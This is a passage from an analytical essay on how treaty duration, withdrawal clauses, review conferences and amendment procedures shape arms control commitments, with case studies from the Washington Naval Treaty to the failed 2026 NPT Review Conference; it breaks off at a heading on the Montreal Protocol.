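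More than half of the agreements in the sample also had a fixed term. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) uses a formal model to show that states should prefer a fixed term more often when future conditions are hard to predict and when they dislike risk, and less often when renegotiation is burdensome. The sample supported all three predictions. About 60 percent of the agreements dealt with matters where a shock could change who gained from cooperation, or where it was unclear how the agreement would work in practice. Koremenos also points to the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to be permanent, but West Germany and Italy would not renounce nuclear weapons for good under an untested treaty. The negotiators settled on a term of 25 years,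 after which the parties would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent.

In *Exit, No Exit* (2010), Koremenos and Nau studied the withdrawal clauses of 86 agreements. They argued that states fit these clauses to the problem they face, with longer notice periods where a sudden departure would hurt the others most. Finke calculates that a four-month notice period falls at the 28th percentile of these agreements, so most of them require more notice than that. The NPT requires three months. That gives other states less time to react to a new nuclear power than many treaties give for much smaller matters, which fits the idea that states want a quick way out when their survival may be at stake.

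Copelovitch and Putnam, in *Design in Context* (2014), objected that this line of research treats each agreement as if the parties had never met. They found that earlier agreements between the same states also shape the duration and exit terms of new ones. Two governments negotiating their fifth agreement know how the first four went, so they may want different terms than they would in a first agreement. Researchers who leave out this history could mistake the effect of experience for the effect of uncertainty. Koremenos's account may still hold, but the objection makes it risky to copy the exit clause of a successful treaty between old partners into a treaty between states with no such record.

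Domestic politics also affects how long countries agree to be bound. In *Never Let Me Go*, Huikuri and Shim (2024) studied 2,536 bilateral investment treaties, which protect companies from one country when they invest in the other. These treaties all address much the same problem, but some allow exit at any time and others only after decades. Democracies whose companies invest abroad agreed to longer commitments with less democratic partners than with other democracies. Their explanation is that a democracy weighs the risk that its partner will seize its companies' factories against the risk that its own voters will later want regulations that foreign companies could challenge.

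### What each device does to a new government's choice

Huikuri and Shim compare treaties by their effective commitment period, which is how long a state stays bound if it ratifies a treaty and tries to leave the next day. This period varies greatly among some well-known treaties.

| Treaty | When a party may leave | Notice | Duties after exit | Shortest commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, since 1995 | Any time | 3 months | None | 3 months |
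| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Any time | 6 months | None | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement | Notice possible after 3 years | 1 year | None | 4 years |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Not before the end of 1936 | 2 years | None | About 13 years |
| Energy Charter Treaty | Notice possible after 5 years | 1 year | 20 years for existing investments | 26 years for those investments |

If a treaty has a fixed term, a new government that dislikes it can wait for it to lapse. But the limits can outlast the legal obligation if both sides still want them. The first American-Soviet agreement on long-range missiles, the SALT I Interim Agreement, expired in October 1977 after five years, and each government announced separately that it would keep to the limits while talks on a successor continued. Negotiators can also set a fixed term for only part of a treaty. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001,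 ten years after the last missiles were destroyed, but the ban on the missiles remained. When the United States later suspected Russia of testing a forbidden missile, it had no right to inspect the sites.

An **extension option** lets the parties keep an existing treaty without negotiating a new one, often without another ratification. A new government only has to decide by a deadline whether to extend, but it can't extend the treaty alone. START I allowed extensions of five years at a time. The United States and Russia let it expire in December 2009 because they expected to finish a replacement soon, and then had no inspections for more than a year. The replacement, New START, allowed only one extension, of up to five years.

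**Automatic renewal.** Some investment treaties run for a set term and then renew automatically unless a party gives notice within a short window. A government that misses the window, or takes office just after it closes, may have to wait years for the next one.

**Unlimited duration with notice.** Here too, doing nothing keeps the treaty in force. A new government that wants to leave must say so publicly and then wait, which gives opponents of withdrawal at home and abroad a chance to respond. But it doesn't need anyone else's agreement to leave, and the treaty sets no date when supporters and sceptics must discuss what should change.

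**A ban on early exit.** The Paris Agreement's exit terms barred early withdrawal, so the United States was outside the agreement for only 107 days after Trump first withdrew. Huikuri and Shim conclude that the terms essentially muted the withdrawal's effect. This result depended on Trump losing the 2020 election, and the ban offered no protection when he returned to office.

**Some treaty duties continue after a country leaves.** Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty in January 2016. The following year the British oil company Rockhopper brought a claim against it over a refused drilling licence, and in 2022 it won about €190 million, although a review committee annulled the award in 2025. A new government gains little by leaving a treaty with such duties, at least for investments already made. Arms control treaties rarely let a private company or a court enforce old duties, but destroying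 weapons can have a similar effect. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty. When it ended in 2019, the United States and Russia were free to build new missiles but could not recover the old ones.

### The supreme-interests clause

Since the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, most nuclear arms control treaties have let a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". Rodgers and Williams find the same wording in the NPT, the INF Treaty, New START and the convention banning biological weapons. A party that withdraws must also tell the others what those events are.

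The words "if it decides" leave the judgment to the withdrawing state, so no court or committee has to agree that the events were extraordinary. A new government cannot leave simply by announcing that it has changed its mind, but it can meet the formal condition by describing almost any serious threat. The events need not involve the treaty partner. The United States blamed third countries and terrorists when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but blamed Russian violations when it left the INF Treaty.

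Governments have sometimes announced in advance which events they would consider extraordinary enough to justify withdrawal. In 1972 the United States declared that it might leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. They missed that deadline, but the United States stayed in the treaty for another quarter of a century. When Russia signed New START in 2010, it said that a build-up of American missile defences threatening its nuclear forces would be grounds for withdrawal. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton replied that such one-sided statements do not change anyone's legal obligations. But they give a later leader a ready-made justification for leaving, and they warn the partner which actions might end the treaty.

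Other treaties go further and forbid a state to complete its withdrawal during a war. The treaty banning nuclear weapons requires twelve months' notice, and a party at war when the notice ends stays bound until the war is over. The convention banning anti-personnel mines has a similar rule. Ukraine could not leave that convention while fighting Russia, so in 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead, although the convention has no provision for suspension. If a government believes its survival is at stake, a ban on leaving may only change how it stops complying.

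### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

A state may give notice of withdrawal to get better terms rather than to leave. Helfer gives the example of the United States, which withdrew and threatened to withdraw to press the International Labour Organization and UNESCO to change, and returned once they had. A notice period gives both sides time to bargain. Three of the best-known withdrawals from arms control treaties show when states use it this way.

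The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty was to last at least until 31 December 1936, and would then continue until two years after any party gave notice to end it. That notice would end the treaty for all five, and they had to hold a conference within a year of receiving it.

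Many Japanese naval officers resented having their fleet limited to three-fifths the size of the American fleet. In 1933 and 1934 the navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, forced out many of the admirals who had supported the naval treaties. The cabinet decided in September 1934 to end the treaty. In talks in London that autumn, Japan demanded equality, but the Americans and the British refused. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the earliest date allowed.

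Most of the bargaining thus took place before the notice. The required conference opened in London in December 1935, but Japan repeated its demand and walked out in January. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) analyses which concessions states will make to reach agreement with a rising power. In this case the other states offered too little to satisfy Japan. A fixed term had let the coffee exporters adjust their quotas every few years, but they were arguing over a few percentage points. Japan wanted to go from three-fifths of the American total to parity, and officials in Washington saw this as giving up the western Pacific.

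The two years' notice did not change Japan's decision, but it gave the other powers time to respond. The United States, Britain and France used the conference to agree on a new treaty, signed in March 1936, which limited the size of ships but not their number. The notice period also took away most of Japan's head start. Its navy had requested designs for the battleship *Yamato* in October 1934, before the notice, but did not lay down the ship until November 1937. Britain had begun two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the old limits ended. Japan, Britain and the United States began no new battleships between the notice and the end of the limits, although several Japanese cruisers had exceeded their permitted weight for years. France and Italy did not wait, as Italy had begun two battleships in October 1934 and France began another in 1935.

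### The United States and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted the United States and the Soviet Union to a small number of missile defences, so that neither could hope to attack first and then shoot down the other's surviving missiles. It had no expiry date, but its supreme-interests clause let either party withdraw with six months' notice. George W. Bush took office in January 2001 after campaigning for a national missile defence, which the treaty prohibited.

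American and Russian officials discussed the treaty for most of that year. The Americans proposed that both countries withdraw together. The Russians were prepared to tolerate more testing if the treaty stayed in place, but Bush did not want Russia to have a say in American tests. In October the Pentagon postponed several tests that might have broken the treaty. On 13 December Bush gave notice of withdrawal. The notice, as Rodgers and Williams record, cited states and terrorist groups seeking weapons of mass destruction, and countries developing long-range missiles. It contained no accusation that Russia had violated the treaty.

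Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. During the next six months the two governments negotiated a different treaty. The Moscow Treaty, signed in May 2002, limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. The ABM Treaty ended on 13 June. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never entered into force. On 15 June the Americans broke ground for interceptor silos in Alaska.

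The notice period kept the withdrawal orderly but gave no one a real chance to stop it. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued, arguing that the president needed the consent of Congress. A judge dismissed the case in December 2002, more than six months after the treaty had ended, which would have been too late to prevent the withdrawal even if they had won. The long-term harm is harder to judge, because Putin presented several new nuclear weapons in 2018 as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal but may have wanted some of them anyway.

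### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and in February 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. On 12 March North Korea gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal under the treaty's supreme-interests clause.

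The notice period led directly to negotiations. The United Nations Security Council asked North Korea in May to reconsider, and American diplomats met its representatives in New York in June. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it in return for American assurances against the use of force and a promise of further talks. A second crisis followed in 1994, when North Korea removed fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors take the measurements they wanted. That October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. North Korea's founding leader, Kim Il Sung, had died three months before the signing, but his son continued the arrangement, and the freeze lasted until December 2002.

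In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, and the Agreed Framework broke down. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day. Finke notes that North Korea blamed hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. It argued that it had only suspended its 1993 withdrawal notice, so one day of the three-month notice period remained.

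Whether this was lawful depends on whether North Korea had revoked its notice of withdrawal in June 1993 or only paused it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to revoke such a notice before it takes effect, but does not mention pausing one. If North Korea had in effect revoked its notice, it had to give a new one and wait until 10 April 2003. Some governments also denied that its reasons met the treaty's test for withdrawal, an objection that still applied after the three months had passed. The members never reached a common position. At their meeting that spring, the chairman held on to North Korea's nameplate instead of ruling on whether it should be displayed. Even a lawful withdrawal would not have excused earlier violations because, as Helfer points out, a state remains responsible for what it did before its exit took effect.

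The dispute over the dates had little practical effect. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the council took no action. Koremenos (2014) observes that the NPT has no formal punishment provisions, even though its members face severe enforcement problems. She argues that in such cases states implicitly understand that punishment is possible. The United Nations did impose sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear weapons, but only after the country's first nuclear test in October 2006, more than three years after it announced its exit.

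North Korea was the only one of the three states to use its notice period to get a better deal. It wanted security assurances, fuel and recognition, which the United States could provide. Japan and the United States wanted the freedom to build what the treaties prohibited, and their partners could offer nothing of equal value without giving up the treaty. The United States had a similar demand when it gave notice on the INF Treaty in February 2019. It said it would stay if Russia destroyed its new missile, but Russia refused to admit a violation, and the treaty ended in August. A notice period is more likely to save a treaty when the departing government has a grievance that the others can settle. The North Korean case also suggests requiring a state that halts its withdrawal to begin a new notice period if it later decides to leave.

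### Does one withdrawal weaken later cooperation?

When a state withdraws from a treaty, the other members may become less willing to make new agreements with it. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* tested this with multilateral treaties registered at the United Nations between 1945 and 2010. States ratified these treaties 74,255 times and withdrew unilaterally only 572 times. Because one exit can encourage others, Schmidt studied 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave.

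The study measured how often states ratified agreements with the departing state before and after its exit, and compared the change among members of the abandoned treaty with the change among non-members. Over the following seven years, members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with that state than they otherwise would have. Non-members did not react in the same way. Withdrawals are public, so a general reputation for unreliability should have made non-members more cautious too. Schmidt concludes that withdrawal mainly damages relations with the partners who experienced it. The damage was larger when the exit attracted more attention, and it spread to agreements on other subjects only after withdrawals from security and economic treaties.

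The comparison removes changes that affected both groups equally, such as a general decline in treaty-making, but it cannot entirely rule out that relations between the departing state and its partners were already getting worse. The study also counts agreements without measuring how demanding they are, and leaves out bilateral treaties such as the ABM Treaty. American and Russian leaders signed a new arms treaty before the notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty had run out. A loss of 7.9 percent is probably too small to determine whether a government leaves, particularly if the loss will fall on its successors.

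### Do flexible arms control agreements last longer?

Rodgers and Williams describe an "irreversibility paradox", in which states want their rivals' arms reductions to be permanent but want to be able to reverse their own. They compared six agreements, including the INF Treaty, New START, the Iran nuclear deal and the convention banning biological weapons, and concluded that the more flexible ones were more durable. They argue that voters and legislatures accept flexible agreements more readily, and that states can adapt these agreements when the security environment changes.

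The six cases offer only modest support for this. The study is a self-described "first cut", and the agreements it compares differed in almost every respect. According to the study, only the biological weapons convention was still in force and working relatively well. That convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with a large secret weapons programme. The INF Treaty and New START had nearly identical withdrawal clauses but different histories, so the clause alone cannot explain how long they lasted. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces interviewed for the study, offered another explanation for the long pause in making plutonium for weapons: the states involved already had enough.

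In *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, a master's thesis at the University of Denver, Budlong (2021) examined 29 agreements that had entered into force. She looked for combinations of features shared by the agreements that lasted more than 24 years, which she counted as long-lived. These tended to include at least one state with nuclear weapons. A long life was also associated with having a body to settle disputes and, more surprisingly, with having no verification. Seventeen of the 29 agreements had no verification.

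Budlong's results do not show that inspections shorten a treaty's life. States may leave out verification when a treaty asks little of them, and then have little reason to abandon it. The 24-year cut-off also works against newer agreements, since none made after 1997 could have passed it when Budlong wrote. She counted an agreement as still alive if a later one had replaced it, and recorded each feature only as present or absent, so satellite monitoring counted the same as inspectors on the ground. Budlong acknowledges most of these problems and suggests that later researchers use survival analysis. Her thesis did not test withdrawal clauses or account for expiry dates, so it can't show whether a different exit clause would have made any of the 29 agreements last longer.

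## What do periodic review conferences achieve?

A review conference brings the parties to a treaty together at set intervals to assess how it is working and agree on what to do next. Unlike a withdrawal clause, which matters only when a government wants to leave, a review conference takes place whether or not any party is unhappy. The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have held eleven since 1975, and the last three ended without an agreed assessment.

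### How an NPT review conference works

Article VIII of the NPT required a conference five years after the treaty entered into force in 1970, and let a majority of the parties call further ones at five-year intervals. The parties have held one every five years since, except that the pandemic delayed the 2020 conference until 2022.

A Preparatory Committee, open to every party, meets for about two weeks in each of the three years before a conference. It prepares the agenda, chooses a president and discusses possible recommendations. In the next cycle, the committee is due to meet in Vienna in 2028, Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030, before a conference in New York in 2031 (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*).

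The conference lasts about four weeks. After the opening speeches, delegates divide into three main committees, which deal broadly with disarmament, with inspections and the spread of weapons, and with civilian nuclear energy. The president combines their drafts into a final document, which usually assesses the past five years and lists steps for the next five.

The parties adopt the final document by consensus, which means that no party formally objects. The rules of procedure allow a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, but the parties have never adopted a final document that way. A disarmament plan adopted over the objections of the United States or Russia would achieve little. A final document is normally a political commitment and does not amend the treaty. But if all the parties use it to agree on what a provision means, article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires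 anyone interpreting the treaty to take that agreement into account.

### The bargain of 1995

The NPT's original 25-year term ran out in 1995, and the parties had to decide by majority whether to extend the treaty for a fixed period, for several periods or permanently. More than 100 of the 178 parties backed a Canadian proposal to make it permanent, enough to win a vote. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, wanted to avoid a vote because it would have put a large dissenting minority on record.

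He assembled a package, which the parties adopted without a vote, that made the treaty permanent. In return, the Preparatory Committee would discuss substance as well as procedure, and review conferences would consider future steps as well as past performance. The parties also agreed on disarmament goals, including a treaty by 1996 to ban nuclear tests. A separate resolution called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Rauf (2026), who helped draft the new review process as a Canadian delegate, considers that resolution essential to winning over the Arab states.

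Critics of the package argued that states without nuclear weapons had given up their best bargaining tool. As long as the treaty had an end date, the nuclear powers needed the other parties' votes to extend it and had to offer something in return. Making the treaty permanent removed the deadline that had put pressure on them to keep their promises. Negotiators did finish the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force because nine of the states that must ratify it have not done so. Rauf points out that none of the steps in the Middle East resolution has been carried out in 31 years.

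An end date probably wouldn't have achieved much more, though. A state that let the NPT lapse to punish Washington or Moscow would also have freed its own neighbours to build nuclear weapons, so a threat to do so was hard to believe. The world's nuclear arsenals peaked in the 1980s, when the treaty still had its end date. Stockpiles kept falling for years after 1995, and *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) dates the stagnation in reductions to the last decade. The end date seems to have given states leverage mainly just before the vote. A second 25-year term would have given them that leverage again in 2020, but the pandemic kept the parties from holding their conference that year.

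### The record since 1975

| Year | Final document | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Adopted | Pace of disarmament, but no party blocked agreement |
| 1980 | None | Disarmament and the lack of a test ban |
| 1985 | Adopted | Test ban; the text recorded both views |
| 1990 | None | Test ban |
| 1995 | None on the review, but the treaty became permanent | Nuclear powers' disarmament record |
| 2000 | Adopted | Iraq's compliance, settled after the scheduled close |
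| 2005 | None | Status of earlier promises; Iran; the Middle East |
| 2010 | Adopted | Disarmament deadlines and the Middle East, settled by compromise |
| 2015 | None | Date for a conference on a Middle East weapons-free zone |
| 2022 | None | Russian occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | None | Wording on Iran |

Four of the eleven conferences produced an agreed final document. Sources disagree on whether the 1995 conference succeeded. The United Nations' *2015 Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* lists it among the failures, because the parties could not agree on how well the treaty had worked. *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the conferences, lists it among the successes.

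Until 1995 the parties mostly argued about whether the nuclear powers were disarming fast enough. The last three conferences each broke down over a regional conflict. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a demand by Egypt and other Arab states for a conference on a Middle East zone by March 2016, as Physics Today reported in *Nonproliferation treaty talks end in acrimony* (2015). In 2022 Russia alone rejected the text over two paragraphs about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which its troops had seized. Parties that disagree about how fast to disarm can agree on vague wording, but such wording is much harder to find when the text would name one country as a violator.

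### The 2026 conference

The 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April, two months after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Iran had not let inspectors into the nuclear sites the United States had bombed in June 2025, as AP noted in *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). On the first day, the American delegation objected at length to Iran's nomination as one of the conference's largely ceremonial vice-presidents.

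The president of the 2026 NPT Review Conference, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, tried to leave more time for bargaining than his predecessors had left. He circulated a full draft on 5 May, early in the second week. Rauf credits him with consulting all the parties instead of a chosen few. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report that the text went through five versions and shrank from 13 pages to eight.

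Most of the cuts removed text that the nuclear powers disliked. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the passages removed between the first draft and the last included references to the urgency of disarmament, criticism of growing arsenals, a call for a successor to New START, a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, and a statement that making the treaty permanent did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons permanently. On the last night, Viet dropped paragraphs on North Korea's weapons, safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia plant, and American nuclear weapons stationed in allied countries.

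He also weakened the plan for the review process. Earlier drafts would have required the nuclear powers to report on their disarmament and discuss the reports with the other parties in every cycle. Elbahtimy found that the last draft required this only in the next cycle, in a "private plenary" that would probably have excluded outside observers.

The last draft still called for ratifying the test ban treaty and maintaining national halts on nuclear testing, but it dropped other language on testing. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, calls the wording on testing a bright spot, because most of the parties kept meaningful support for the test ban treaty in the text over strong American opposition. Rauf complains that the draft lost its recognition of a norm against testing and says this makes new tests easier to justify.

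The paragraph on Iran was the only one still in brackets, which usually mark text that delegates have not agreed on. It expressed concern about states that break their inspection agreements and ended with "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused to be singled out and objected that Viet had removed language about the attacks on its nuclear sites.

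On 22 May, Viet announced that the parties could not agree and that he would not put the document forward for adoption. In 2022 his predecessor had presented the final text, so Russia had to reject it publicly. Viet told reporters that he had wanted to stay neutral and that no state had blocked consensus, since he had never asked for it. According to Rauf, the idea reportedly came from China.

An attempt to save the part about the review process then failed too. According to the United Nations account, the United States proposed adopting those paragraphs as a separate decision, with Japan's support, but Russia and China opposed this. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the request to Viet and lists Iran, along with Russia and China, among the states that blocked it.

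### Explanations of the 2026 failure

The delegations blamed each other. The American representative said Iran had held the treaty's members hostage, and Iran accused the United States and its allies of trying to justify unlawful attacks. Russia's representative complained that many delegations had come to settle political scores.

Most outside analysts accept that the Iran paragraph ended the talks but disagree about how much of the failure it explains. Chatham House calls the Iran conflict the primary cause, but thinks other disputes could also have ended the talks, such as South Korea's objection to the omission of North Korea or the unresolved argument over Zaporizhzhia. Wan thinks the focus on Iran hid how little the draft contained. Rauf and Kimball put more of the blame on the five recognised nuclear powers, which quarrelled in public but worked together to remove disarmament commitments.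 *A Broken Bargain*, by the British security think tank BASIC, attributes the failure to governments treating disarmament and non-proliferation as separate duties, so that each side presses the other to act without acting itself. Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them.

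Under the consensus rule, a single unresolved dispute can block agreement, which helps explain why so many of these accounts sound plausible. Suppose a conference faces five independent disputes and has an 80 percent chance of settling each. Its chance of settling all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Removing one dispute raises this only to about 41 percent. Real disputes are not independent, since delegates trade concessions between them, but the example shows why an agreement on Iran might not have been enough to produce consensus.

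The weakness of the draft is a less convincing explanation for the breakdown, because weakening a text normally makes agreement easier. It could have caused the failure only if some governments preferred no document to a poor one. Elbahtimy found widespread indifference among the treaty's traditional supporters, but he also thought an agreement seemed within reach until the end. The United States said it was ready to accept the last version. Since Viet never asked the parties to adopt it, no other government had to say whether it would have objected.

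Earlier conferences settled some similar disputes. In 1985 the United States opposed a call for a test ban, and the conference's president, Mohamed Shaker of Egypt, wrote a paragraph recording both the majority's view and the dissent. Chatham House stresses that Washington and Moscow cooperated that year although their arsenals were near their Cold War peak. In 2000 the United States and Iraq argued over Iraq's compliance past the scheduled end of the conference. They settled on a statement that inspectors, who had left Iraq in 1998, could not give any assurance of its compliance. Such compromises work when both sides want an agreed document more than they want to win the argument. In 2026 the United States and Iran had been at war weeks before the conference, and neither appeared to want a document that much.

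### Reviews without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspections to rely on when a review conference fails. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes the convention as a decentralised arrangement in which members voluntarily exchange information, discuss new science at review conferences and consult each other about suspected violations.

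The conferences did not stop the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme. During the first review, in March 1980, the United States asked about an outbreak of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk the year before. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the conference adopted its final declaration by consensus. The outbreak had come from a military laboratory. The review let the United States raise its suspicion but gave it no way to check the Soviet answer.

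From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and accept visits. George W. Bush's government rejected the draft in July 2001, six months after he took office. It argued that visits would not catch cheats and would expose defence secrets. Wasil and colleagues note that it also feared exposing companies' proprietary information. On the last day of that year's review conference, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The chairman suspended the conference for a year to prevent it from failing outright.

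When delegates returned in November 2002, they agreed only to hold annual meetings on a few set subjects. Those meetings kept officials and scientists in contact, and in 2006 the members created a small permanent staff to support the meetings. In 2022 the members set up a working group whose subjects again included verification. Review conferences kept the question of verification open for two decades, but the convention still has no inspections.

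### What reviews can do

Supporters of review conferences argue that a fixed date forces a new government to take a position on a treaty it might otherwise neglect. The NPT's schedule does this fairly well. The conferences are normally five years apart, so a four-year presidency can pass without one, as Trump's first did when the 2020 conference was postponed. But the Preparatory Committee normally meets in three of the other four years, so almost any new government soon has to send a delegation and explain its policy. In 2026 the Netherlands and other states proposed cutting the committee's three sessions to two. Rauf objected that this would leave less time to question the nuclear powers about their disarmament, and the proposal failed.

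A new government may take a hostile position. In 2000 Bill Clinton's government joined a consensus on thirteen steps towards disarmament, which included ratifying the test ban treaty and preserving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. By the 2005 conference, George W. Bush had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and opposed the test ban treaty, and his delegation did not want the earlier promises to guide the review. Delegates spent more than a week arguing about the agenda. *Politics and Protection* (Johnson, 2005) reports that few people were surprised when the conference closed without any substantive agreement. Barack Obama wanted the 2010 conference to succeed, and it produced a plan with 64 actions. The 2005 and 2010 conferences made the American position visible, but there is little sign that they changed it.

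Reviews have a better record of clarifying what a treaty means. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but its articles do not expressly ban their use. At a review conference in 1996, the members agreed that any use would in effect violate the convention. They have also repeatedly confirmed that it covers organisms made with new techniques, so they did not need to amend it. These agreements were easier to reach because no member openly wanted the opposite reading.

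An agreed interpretation is less secure when governments disagree about the treaty's purpose. In 2000 the five nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. In 2026, according to Rauf, the United States said in its closing statement, "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty ...". A failed conference may protect earlier promises. The last draft in 2026 "recalled" the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 instead of reaffirming them. If the parties had adopted it, a later government could have cited the weaker wording as the parties' current view.

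Review conferences give small states a hearing. The thirteen disarmament steps agreed in 2000 came largely out of talks between the nuclear powers and the New Agenda Coalition, which included Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. The consensus rule also lets any small state veto the final document, but small states usually want that document more than the nuclear powers do, so they lose more by blocking it. Their influence also depends on how the president runs the talks. In 2022, negotiators did much of the drafting in small groups. The Arms Control Association's *10th NPT Review Conference* describes this as the most efficient method, but one that leaves out smaller delegations.

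Governments that lose an argument at a review can take it elsewhere. *From NPT Review Conference to the UN General Assembly*, by PNND, a network of legislators who support disarmament, argues that the failed 2015 conference helped build support for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The General Assembly can act by majority, and 122 states voted for the ban treaty at a UN conference in 2017. None of the nuclear powers has joined it, so the small states gained a treaty of their own but did not change the policies they had complained about.

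### Does a failed review weaken a treaty?

Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Elbahtimy argues that repeated failure to agree on a final document weakens the NPT even though its daily work continues, because a treaty draws strength from its members' acceptance and investment as well as from its text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded reporters that the parties' legal obligations remain, but she too urged the parties to take the three failures very seriously. In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues 2026), for which War on the Rocks interviewed five experts, Ankit Panda judged the treaty "not broken, but bent".

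There is little early evidence that failed review conferences drive states away. The NPT had 114 parties at the end of 1980, the year a review conference first failed, and 133 at the end of 1985, according to VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2020). After the 1990 conference failed, South Africa joined in 1991, and China and France joined in 1992. North Korea is the only state to have announced that it was leaving. It did so in 1993, after a failed conference, and again in 2003, after a successful one.

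These figures are less useful for judging the recent failures. The treaty now has 190 or 191 parties, depending on whether one counts North Korea, so hardly any states are left to join. The conferences had also never before failed three times in a row. And the rivalries that make a conference fail can damage a treaty in other ways. Iran, for example, stopped admitting inspectors to its bombed sites because of the attacks, almost a year before the 2026 conference broke down. Eleven conferences are too few to separate the effect of a failed review from the effect of the quarrel behind it.

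The NPT is still in force after three failed reviews, which shows that a permanent treaty can survive without agreed final documents. Its text does not make its duration depend on them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites under separate agreements with each state. If the treaty had required renewal by consensus at every review, it could have lapsed as early as 1980.

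The NPT's survival does not show that its failed review conferences were harmless, because states have strong reasons to stay in the treaty however badly a conference goes. Leaving would alarm their neighbours and invite sanctions. A government that has lost faith in the treaty can stay in it while refusing stricter inspections or building up the technology it would need for a weapon. Wan sees a risk that the treaty will become irrelevant without anyone leaving, and notes that some states without nuclear weapons are relying more on their allies' arsenals and discussing new arrangements for nuclear protection. If members are losing confidence in the NPT, such choices would probably show it years before any withdrawal.

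## How can a treaty's terms be updated without a new ratification?

A treaty can also become irrelevant because its text is out of date. A list of forbidden chemicals will not include a compound that chemists invent later, and inspection procedures written for one missile may not suit its successor. Parties usually fix this with an amendment, which they must negotiate and ratify much as they did the original treaty. In July 2005 the parties to a convention on protecting nuclear material agreed to extend it to power plants and domestic storage. Two-thirds of them had to ratify the change, and it did not enter into force until May 2016.

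Reopening a treaty also gives an unwilling government a chance to block the change or leave. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited the tanks, artillery and aircraft held by two blocs. In 1999, after one bloc had dissolved, the parties signed an adapted version with national limits. NATO's members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, and only four former Soviet states ratified it. Russia cited this refusal as one reason for suspending the original treaty in 2007, and it withdrew in 2023.

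Some treaties' rules make amendments unlikely to take effect even when the parties have no dispute. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a third of the parties must support holding an amendment conference. A majority of all parties must then vote for the amendment, with none against, and every state that voted for it must ratify it before it binds anyone. With 193 parties, at least 97 must vote in favour. If each of those 97 had a 99 percent chance of ratifying within five years, independently of the others, the chance of all 97 ratifying in that time would be 0.99⁹⁷, or about 38 percent. If all 193 voted in favour, it would fall to about 14 percent, because each extra supporter adds another parliament that can delay the change.

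Many treaties include a simplified amendment procedure, which lets the parties change technical terms without a new ratification by every party. A legislature approves the procedure once, when it approves the treaty. The procedures in the Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the START treaties differ in what the parties may change and who can block a change.

### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

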